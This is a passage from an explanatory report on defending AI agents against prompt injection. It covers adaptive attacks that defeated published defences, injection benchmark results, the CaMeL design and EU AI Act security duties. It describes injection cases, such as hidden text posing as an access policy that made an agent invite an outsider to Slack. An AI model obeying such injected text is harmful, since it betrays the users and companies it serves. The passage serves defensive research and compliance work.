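These competitions attacked models, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack with little computing power. The new team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned an attack for each defence. Its automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored how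 close each came to success, and used the best to write the next batch. In one version, the team also retrained the attacking model as it went, so that it improved. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest.

Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model on the user's task. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to show the model which passages to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. One successful text was written as an access policy that required the agent to invite an outsider to the company's Slack before continuing with the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't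 prevent this attack, because the model treats the invitation as part of carrying out the request.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these results, since each test followed a different original set-up. They also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. Deployers have reason to care about cost too, since a defence that takes a day of rented computing to defeat may deter a petty invoice fraudster but would hardly deter a criminal group that can reuse the attack on a thousand companies.

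### What developers reported in 2026

Models have since become much harder to hijack with known attacks. Gray Swan has turned its competitions into a benchmark of indirect injections for coding, tool use and computer use (operating a screen as a person would). In September 2026, two developers published results on nearly identical versions of this benchmark, both reporting the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

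Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent for 15, across 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 per cent for 15 attempts, down from 27.0 per cent for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models ran with different safeguards.

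The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, and developers can prepare for similar ones. Gray Swan gives the leading laboratories the attack data on their own models for training, but holds some back so that the benchmark stays useful. OpenAI's internal test, in which Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, should be read with similar caution because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models.

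Anthropic did publish results against attackers that adapt. For coding agents, it used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering. The "probes" in the last column are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

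| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but considerably less robust against the stronger one. A company choosing between them based on the earlier attacker's results would have wrongly expected Opus 5 to be more robust against the stronger attacker too. The probes helped every model, but even with them the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

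Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment, and they risk being detected with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for an agent that one company built for itself, but less convincing for a product on general sale. The invoice fraudster could subscribe to the same agent, practise on his own inbox for a month without anyone noticing, and send the wholesaler only the invoice that worked best.

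When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse by customers therefore left those customers more exposed to injection attacks by third parties. Fable 5.1 may be slightly less resistant than its result suggests, because the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous requests. Because of this rerouting, the model that processes a deployer's documents may not be the one named in the contract.

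A model's resistance to injection is also separate from how reliably it refuses malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, shows that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

Such figures go out of date quickly. Fable 5.1's card is dated 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor on 9 November. A deployer that based its assurance case on the old card had about ten weeks before it needed new figures.

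### What a clean result proves

When testers make 300 independent attempts to hijack an agent and all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt works with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0099, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is close to 1 per cent per attempt. For any test in which every attempt fails, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

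Attackers can try again, so even an attack with a 1 per cent success rate is likely to work eventually. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attack that works 0.5 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. At 1 per cent, which the 300 clean tests don't rule out, the chance is 87 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 200 tries is at most 5 per cent, testers would need about 11,700 attempts without a success.

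OpenAI's 99.79 per cent figure leaves 0.21 per cent of queries on which the attack worked. By the same calculation, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 34 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with no particular target can also spread attempts across companies. If he sends one email to each of 1,000 similar agents that fail 0.1 per cent of the time, one attack will succeed on average.

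Real attempts are seldom independent, though. When CAISI repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times each, average success rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If each attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, two would have been enough to pass 80 per cent. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen in early 2026: attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, a level that independent attempts would have reached after about eight. Evidently, attacks succeed within a few attempts in some situations and take many more in others. The formula therefore overestimates the average effect of repeated attempts, but the average understates the risk to a deployer whose agent resembles one of the easy situations.

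Dependence between attempts also weakens the evidence from a test in which no attack succeeds. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded when the strongest safeguards were on. If all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.27 per cent. If the ten attempts in each environment are near-copies of each other, there are effectively only 110 observations, and the bound is about 2.7 per cent.

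Neither bound applies to an adaptive attacker. The calculation assumes that future attacks will come from the same population as the tested ones, but an attacker picks whatever the testers left out. The browser attacks, for example, were written against the older Opus 4.7, so the clean result shows how well those attacks carry over to Fable 5.1 but little about what someone could write for it. More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this. If CAISI had run its stock attack a million times, it would have measured the 11 per cent success rate more precisely, but the new attack would still have succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

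A test with a strong adaptive attacker establishes a minimum for how much damage attackers can do, since a better attacker could do more. The result is good evidence for rejecting a product or preferring one over another, but it gives little assurance that an attack will fail next year. For that assurance, the deployer needs limits that hold even when the model is deceived.

### Separating the plan from the data

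The wholesaler's payment service, which pays only approved accounts, is one such limit. Developers can build the same kind of limit into the agent itself. In the simplest design, the model only chooses from a fixed menu, such as "show order status" or "pass to a person", and never reads outside text. A more flexible agent fixes its list of steps before it opens any document, so hidden text can't add a step. That text could still change the details of a step, such as the account number in a payment.

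CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with both. It builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and another reads. CaMeL would work as follows for the invoice agent.

1. An employee asks the agent to pay this week's invoices that match a purchase order. The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the invoices, extract the details, compare them with the orders, pay.
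2. A reading model goes through each invoice. It has no tools, and can only return values such as a supplier's name, an amount or an account number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source, and the labels persist through calculations, so that a total based on an emailed figure still counts as emailed.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here the policy says that a payee's account number has to come from the approved supplier list.

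If an invoice contains hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks, the reading model may well return the fraudster's account number. But the interpreter blocks the payment because that number is labeled as coming from the invoice. If the hidden text says to forward the company's mail, nothing happens, because the program was finished before either model saw the invoice and has no step for forwarding mail.

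This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. It also goes further than running the agent in a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that in AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was substantially more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and tool filtering (giving the agent only the tools a task seems to need), with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

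The design's drawbacks will be greater for some jobs than for others. Paying invoices follows a routine that a program can set out in advance. An instruction such as "sort out whatever this supplier is complaining about" is harder to handle, because the agent has to read the complaint to find out what to do, and the design exists to stop a stranger's text from deciding that. Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. If the policies are too strict, staff will get so many approval requests that they start approving them without checking, which restores much of the original risk. Using two models is also likely to be slower and more expensive than using one.

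Several gaps remain even where the design fits.

- **False contents.** The attacker can't redirect the payment but can still lie about an amount or a due date, and a policy has to catch that separately.
- **The request itself.** CaMeL trusts what the user asks. An employee who pastes a supplier's email into the request hands the attacker's text to the planning model.
- **The interpreter.** *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python, some of whose features make it hard to analyse a program before it runs and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a small purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.
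- **Indirect leaks.** An outsider may learn something private from an agent's visible behaviour, for example from how many requests it makes, without ever receiving the data.
- **Several agents.** *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines injections that cross from one agent to another, starting from text that an attacker has planted in a database. If the second agent treats a message from the first as a trusted request, the separation has failed at the point where they meet.

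A deployer can test most designed limits with a handful of cases, which is an advantage over attack success rates. The claim "no account number from an email ever reaches the payee field" is either true or false, and a single counterexample disproves it. But passing a few tests doesn't prove it. Someone must also show that the interpreter and the payment service do what their makers say on every input, including those nobody thought to test.

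### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can prove that some software meets its specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. Its users write the specification and the proof, and a second program, the proof checker, checks every step. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the inputs somebody tested. The difficulty has been the labour, since proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

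Language models are greatly reducing the work of formalising proofs, which means writing them out so that a proof checker can verify every step. In tests before their release in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic. The theorem is pure mathematics, but proofs about software rely on the same kind of checker.

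Trust in an AI-written proof depends on the proof checker, so the proof can come from the same kind of model that is fooled by hidden text in an invoice. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and has itself been verified, so people need to trust only a little code.

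They also need to trust the specification, because the checker can't verify that it is the right one. Theorem Labs claims a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification for *lf-lean*, a project that translated verified software from one proof language to another. People still had to define what counted as a correct translation, though they could do it once for the whole set of tasks. If such a definition is wrong or too narrow, the result is a valid proof of the wrong thing. For example, one could have proved that the link filter bypassed in EchoLeak removed every link written in the usual way, and the attacker's less common link would still have passed.

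A proof also holds only under its stated conditions. Suppose someone proves that a program can't crash with a memory error if it runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and its input stays below a set size. That would be a strong result, because memory errors are among the most common ways for attackers to break into a computer. But the proof wouldn't cover longer inputs or multiple threads. Even a program that never crashes may still send a file to the wrong person.

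For the invoice agent, the most valuable proof would show that, whatever sequence of requests arrives, the payment service never lets the day's unapproved payments total more than €2,000 and never sends money to an account missing from the approved list. That would cover every way of splitting a payment, including ones the testers overlooked. The proof would assume that the list is correct and that the agent has no other route to the bank. If a clerk adds the fraudster to the list after a convincing phone call, the payment service can pay him without breaking the rule. The proof also cannot show that the model ignores hidden instructions, because nobody has a specification of what counts as an instruction in ordinary prose.

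### What to report and when to test again

A developer's attack test results are useful to a deployer only if they include enough detail to interpret. The developer should give the raw counts and say whether they refer to attempts, sessions or scenarios. It should also state the number of tries per scenario, what the attacker knew, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the model had been trained on similar attacks. It should report results for each malicious task alongside the average, so that the deployer can identify the tasks that would harm it.

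Test results also depend on the exact configuration, including safeguards and any fallback model. Even testers can get the configuration wrong. Gray Swan found that in earlier tests of Claude 5 models, runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Anthropic published the correction with new results, which is good practice. Deployers that had relied on the old figures needed to know about the error.

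The deployer has to test the parts of an agent that the developer never saw. Each addition can give attackers a route that earlier tests didn't cover, even if the model stays the same.

| Change to the invoice agent | What may no longer be true | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool: the agent can answer suppliers by email | Company data can't leave through the agent | Plant a marked document, attack through an invoice, and watch outgoing mail for the mark |
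| New data: the agent reads a folder to which suppliers can upload | Outside text arrives only through the inbox | Repeat the injection tests through the folder; check who can alter or poison its contents |
| A wider permission: the agent can issue refunds | All outgoing money passes through the daily cap | Try to exceed the cap by combining refunds and payments |
| A new model, safeguard setting or fallback | The measured attack success rate describes the current product | Repeat the adaptive attacks on the whole agent |
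| A second agent that passes on requests | Requests come only from employees | Attack the second agent and see what reaches the first |

Agents can be unsafe together even if each passed its own tests. For example, connecting an agent that reads strangers' mail to one that reads internal files and sends email creates the conditions for an attack like EchoLeak. After every change, a deployer should therefore work out what an outsider's text can now reach and where it can go from there.

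Few deployers could run thousands of attack attempts after each update, but they don't need that many to check a hard limit. In an afternoon, the wholesaler can try to pay an unlisted account or to exceed the cap with several small payments. If any attempt succeeds, the limit is broken. The wholesaler will have to rely mainly on the developer and the application builder for the attack success rate, and make a few dozen attempts of its own to catch gross failures. If sixty attempts all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be about 5 per cent, so the wholesaler should set its daily cap assuming that an injected instruction will sometimes work.

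## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

In the European Union, whether anyone must legally produce such evidence depends mainly on what the AI system is for. Most of the duties in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Some are products or parts of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act already regulate. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, including biometric identification, education, employment, credit scoring and policing. Paying suppliers isn't one of those purposes, so the Act's security requirements wouldn't apply to the wholesaler's invoice agent, however much money it handled.

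The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores CVs against a job description and ranks them for the recruiter, using a language model that the firm rents. The most likely attack is a prompt injection that an applicant hides in a CV.

In the Act's terms, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Neither has to comply with the high-risk duties yet. In July 2026, days before those duties would have begun for the uses in Annex III, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

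### What the developer must provide

The July amendments left Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, unchanged, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of all three and maintain it throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, so a badly scanned page shouldn't ruin an applicant's score. Cybersecurity is resistance to unauthorised outsiders' attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the developer's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

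That list doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general rule should cover it. The better reading is that an applicant who uses a CV to change the ranking is "unauthorised", because the employer only gave permission to apply for the job. The software firm's lawyer might argue that the applicant was authorised because the employer invited the upload.

The "appropriate" level of security is harder to determine. One paragraph of Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Legislators amended the Act well over a year later but left Article 15 unchanged.

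Other articles specify the evidence that has to accompany the system.

| Evidence or duty | What the developer of a high-risk system must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Write it before sale, keep it current, and hold it for ten years after the system goes on the market | 11, 18 |
| Instructions for use | State the tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known circumstances that could change it | 13 |
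| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 12, 19 |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect experience from real use under a written plan | 72 |
| Correction | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't conform, and tell deployers | 20 |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them | 73 |

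The technical file is close to an assurance case, because the developer must write it to demonstrate compliance. Annex IV lists the required contents, including a description of the cybersecurity measures and dated, signed test reports. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form.

The employer has no right to the whole file, so it relies more on the instructions for use. If the firm states there that it tested the tool against hidden text only in PDF files, the employer knows that the firm has not tested Word documents. A vague statement that the tool "meets industry standards" would not tell the employer what was tested and would hardly satisfy Article 13.

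The duty to report incidents covers only serious ones, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attack in which hidden text moves one applicant from fortieth place to third may not qualify. The firm could then repair the weakness without reporting it, and competitors with the same weakness would not hear about it.

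### The draft standard, step by step

Developers will look to a harmonised standard for the meaning of "appropriate". European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

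The candidate standard for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, a May 2026 draft from CEN-CENELEC titled *Artificial intelligence*. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI, but developers also need ordinary security for servers, networks and office software. A firm could therefore follow every clause and still let intruders in through its sales software, which is how Cathedral reached Anthropic's records.

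The draft sets out the work in an order that a developer can follow from start to finish. For the CV tool, the steps might be as follows.

1. **Circumstances.** The developer describes the setting, the conditions of use and the assets that need protection. Anyone can upload a CV, another company can change the rented model, and the assets include the ranking and all the other applicants' personal data.
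2. **Vulnerabilities.** These are weaknesses in the system itself. The model reads text that a recruiter can't see, and it can't reliably tell a career history from an instruction.
3. **Threats.** These are the ways in which somebody could exploit the weaknesses. One applicant may hide a sentence in a CV. A recruitment agency paid for each placement could do the same for a hundred candidates.
4. **Risks.** The developer combines likelihood with severity and decides which risks need treatment and which it can accept. Hidden text costs nothing to try, so it is likely, and each success pushes a better candidate down the list. An attack that extracts other people's CVs is less likely but would do more damage.
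5. **Measures.** The developer chooses protections for each risk.
6. **Tests.** The developer attacks the system and compares the results with acceptance criteria.
7. **Documentation.** The results of every earlier step go into the file, and what the deployer needs goes into the instructions for use.

The fifth step, the longest, calls for measures under each of the Act's five verbs for each of the five problems in Article 15. CEN-CENELEC define one of these verbs, "control", as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. The firm could enter the following measures against hidden text.

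| Aim | Possible measure in the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Turn each CV into page images and read the text back from them, so that the model receives only what a person could see |
| Detect | Compare that text with the text stored in the file, and flag large differences |
| Respond | Withhold the score of a flagged CV and send it to a recruiter |
| Resolve | Find out how any hidden text got through, repair the converter and score the affected applicants again |
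| Control | Give the tool no power to reject or invite anyone, and have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs |

The measure listed for each aim is a backup in case the measures above it fail. For example, very pale grey text might survive the conversion, but the tool still couldn't send an invitation. An instruction that an applicant writes in plain sight would also survive the conversion, so the sample of low-ranked CVs would still be useful.

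The draft standard has about one page of measures for threats to generative models, compared with about eleven for the five older categories. A firm building on a rented language model may therefore find little guidance on the threats that matter most to it. The draft does define both direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while running, whereas Article 15 mentions only training data.

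The testing clause has separate parts for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and combined red-team exercises, and it covers the lifecycle events that should trigger a new test. One part usefully deals with assumptions about what the attacker knows, since an attack success rate means little without those assumptions.

For the CV tool, testers could take 600 ordinary CVs, make a copy of each with hidden instructions, and count how often the copy reaches a shortlist that the original missed. They should know how the converter works. The firm might decide in advance to accept a success rate of no more than 1 per cent. If no copy succeeded, the upper bound on that rate would be about 0.5 per cent, but only for attacks like those in the test.

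According to its scope statement, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. These probably include few numbers. The part on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, which leaves no room for thresholds for every kind of system. A threshold that suits a recruitment tool could be unsafe for a system that controls a power station, so developers will probably have to set and defend their own.

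CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in the draft's fourth principle that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every possible attack. This is more realistic than a literal reading of Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to "be resilient" against attackers, and it is consistent with Vassilev's theorem about guardrails. A developer can then record a remaining weakness in its file without admitting that it broke the law.

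The third principle lets a developer substitute another measure for a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. The firm behind the CV tool would need this because it can't inspect the data someone else used to train the rented model. It could instead test the model's behaviour for signs of poisoning and obtain written assurances from the supplier. The same principle could also excuse a firm that found proper testing too expensive, unless someone competent reads the justification.

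### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, most of which concern supervision. The employer must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who would have to explain to a director why she ignored the ranking doesn't have that authority. Where the employer controls the input data, such as the job descriptions, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

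The employer must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. That could be too short, since a rejected applicant may complain later and an investigator would want to see what the model received. The employer must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it uses the system on its own staff, for instance to decide promotions, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

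If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If there is a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer first. A single flagged CV would not trigger either duty, but discovering that an agency's candidates had topped every list for months might, because other applicants would have lost a fair chance of work.

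Article 26 doesn't require the employer to test the system by attacking it, or to commission somebody else to do so. The employer's security duties under the Act come largely from the developer's instructions. Connecting the tool to a mailbox is a breach if the instructions prohibit it, but Article 26 adds little if they don't mention mailboxes. EU data protection law provides some further protection, because CVs are personal data and the employer has to protect them in any case. A careful employer would still test the tool with a few doctored CVs after each update.

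### When the employer becomes the developer

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's duties in three situations.

- **It rebrands the system.** An employer that puts its own name on the CV tool becomes the provider, although a contract may divide the work differently.
- **It makes a substantial modification** to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Retraining the tool on the company's past hiring decisions could qualify.
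- **It changes the purpose** of a system so that it becomes high-risk. A manager who uses a general office assistant to rank applicants may bring this about in an afternoon.

The third situation is the easiest to enter by accident. The company would need a technical file, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for an assistant whose inner workings it has never seen. The European Union's July amendments strengthened the company's right to help from the original provider, which must hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The company could then have to meet all of the requirements with almost none of the evidence it needs.

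Ordinary suppliers have less freedom. The software firm must have a written agreement with the company that rents it the model. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Since July, breaches of these duties to cooperate have carried fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The second situation depends on the meaning of "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, whoever made the change. This definition gives developers a reason to list many future changes in advance. A firm could write in its file that it will replace the rented model with each successor, then argue that no replacement is substantial. But models from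 the same company have differed widely in how often attackers could hijack them. After a planned replacement, the firm would still have to maintain an appropriate level of security, but no new assessment would confirm that it does.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. A useful security rule would treat a change of model as planned only if the developer has also documented which attack tests it will repeat and what result would stop the release.

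### Who checks the file

The developer of the CV tool assesses its own compliance. Annex III has eight groups of uses, and Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for groups 2 to 8, which include employment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical file against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* warns that a developer can't produce the necessary documents during this procedure, which only shows whether the earlier work was done.

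Biometric systems, the first group, face stricter rules. Their developers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the technical file and the quality management system, and continues to monitor the latter. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. For products in Annex I, the developer follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve an outside body.

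Without the standard, the maker of a facial recognition system must therefore have it assessed by an outside body. The maker of the CV tool still assesses its own work, but it loses the presumption of conformity and has to devise its own criteria.

The practical case for self-assessment is that notified bodies with AI expertise are scarce, and a year-long queue would delay security updates as well as new products. But self-assessment is weak evidence about security in particular, because a developer's staff usually know which attacks their product was built to stop and may test those most thoroughly. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other groups without a new Act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

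Until then, outsiders mainly examine a system after it is sold. A national authority can demand the file and the logs. Under the July amendments, the AI Office generally supervises the system instead if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and appoint independent experts. The CV tool would stay with the national authority because its maker rents the model, but a rival product from the model's own developer would come under the AI Office. It is not yet clear how often either authority will examine a file before something goes wrong.

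### The Cyber Resilience Act and the largest models

Many AI products also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of hardware and software. It requires manufacturers to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Its reporting rules began to apply in September 2026, and most of its other rules will apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for listed uses take effect.

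Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities treat a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. The European Union copied this rule into the AI Act in July to make it easier to find, without intending to change it. The rule spares developers from proving the same compliance twice, but a declaration about updates and passwords would not show whether hidden text can change a ranking. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness in either law.

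The Cyber Resilience Act applies if the firm sells the CV tool as a program that employers install. It generally doesn't apply if employers only use the tool through a browser, because the Act covers online services mainly where they form part of a product. Two tools with the same model and the same weakness could therefore need different evidence, depending on how employers access them.

Article 55 places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models (including with adversarial attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the July amendments did not postpone them. Developers may rely on a code of practice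 to show compliance, but they are not presumed compliant for following a code, as they would be for following a harmonised standard.

Article 55 does more to protect society from a dangerous or stolen model than to protect a particular customer. Protecting the weights from theft doesn't stop an applicant from manipulating the model with hidden text. The adversarial test results could be useful to the software firm, but only if its supply agreement entitles it to them.

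### Why the EU delayed the duties

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The high-risk duties for products were delayed by a year.

The European Union delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise the rules. Starting on time would have raised costs beyond what legislators thought justified. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, describes the purpose of the changes as preventing legal uncertainty. Members approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

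The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, as CERRE explains. Fixed dates let companies plan and remove the incentive to delay a standard, but the duties will now begin even if the standard isn't ready. The Commission could then issue its own "common specifications" as a substitute.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU delayed the requirements without correcting this. Her criticism is fair for Article 15, whose requirements will be as heavy and as vague in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026.

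The delay also harms the people the Act should protect. Late standards are a good reason to postpone a security assessment, since self-assessments without agreed criteria would have varied greatly in quality, but not to postpone the duties to keep logs, appoint a competent overseer and tell applicants about the tool, none of which depends on a cybersecurity standard. The incident rules in Article 73 were not postponed, but they have little effect for now because they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed.

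Systems already on sale when the duties begin may be exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Once one unit is on the market, the exemption covers further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A developer could rush a CV tool to market in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged, and neither the developer nor a private employer using it would have the high-risk duties. In practice, few AI products stay unchanged for long, and one that did would be a poor choice for security because its maker would have a legal reason not to improve it.

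The draft standard is late. CEN-CENELEC planned to send it to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage known as the enquiry, by August 2025, but did so only on 7 May 2026. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. The standard will not create a presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. Even if the forecast holds, developers will have less than eleven months between publication and the start of the duties for Annex III. The software firm can already work through the draft's seven steps, but some details will probably change as the committee deals with the comments.

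## The UK code, ETSI EN 304 223 and the US control overlays

The AI Act's security requirements do not cover the wholesaler's invoice agent, but a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, does. Published in December 2025, it sets baseline security requirements for all AI systems except those that academics build purely for research. The standard is 16 pages long and free to download, and no law requires anyone to follow it.

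### From joint guidelines to a European standard

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with agencies from 16 other countries, laid the groundwork in November 2023 with their *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies argue that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users seldom know enough about the component to judge its risks. A provider that can't remove a risk should tell those users what they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

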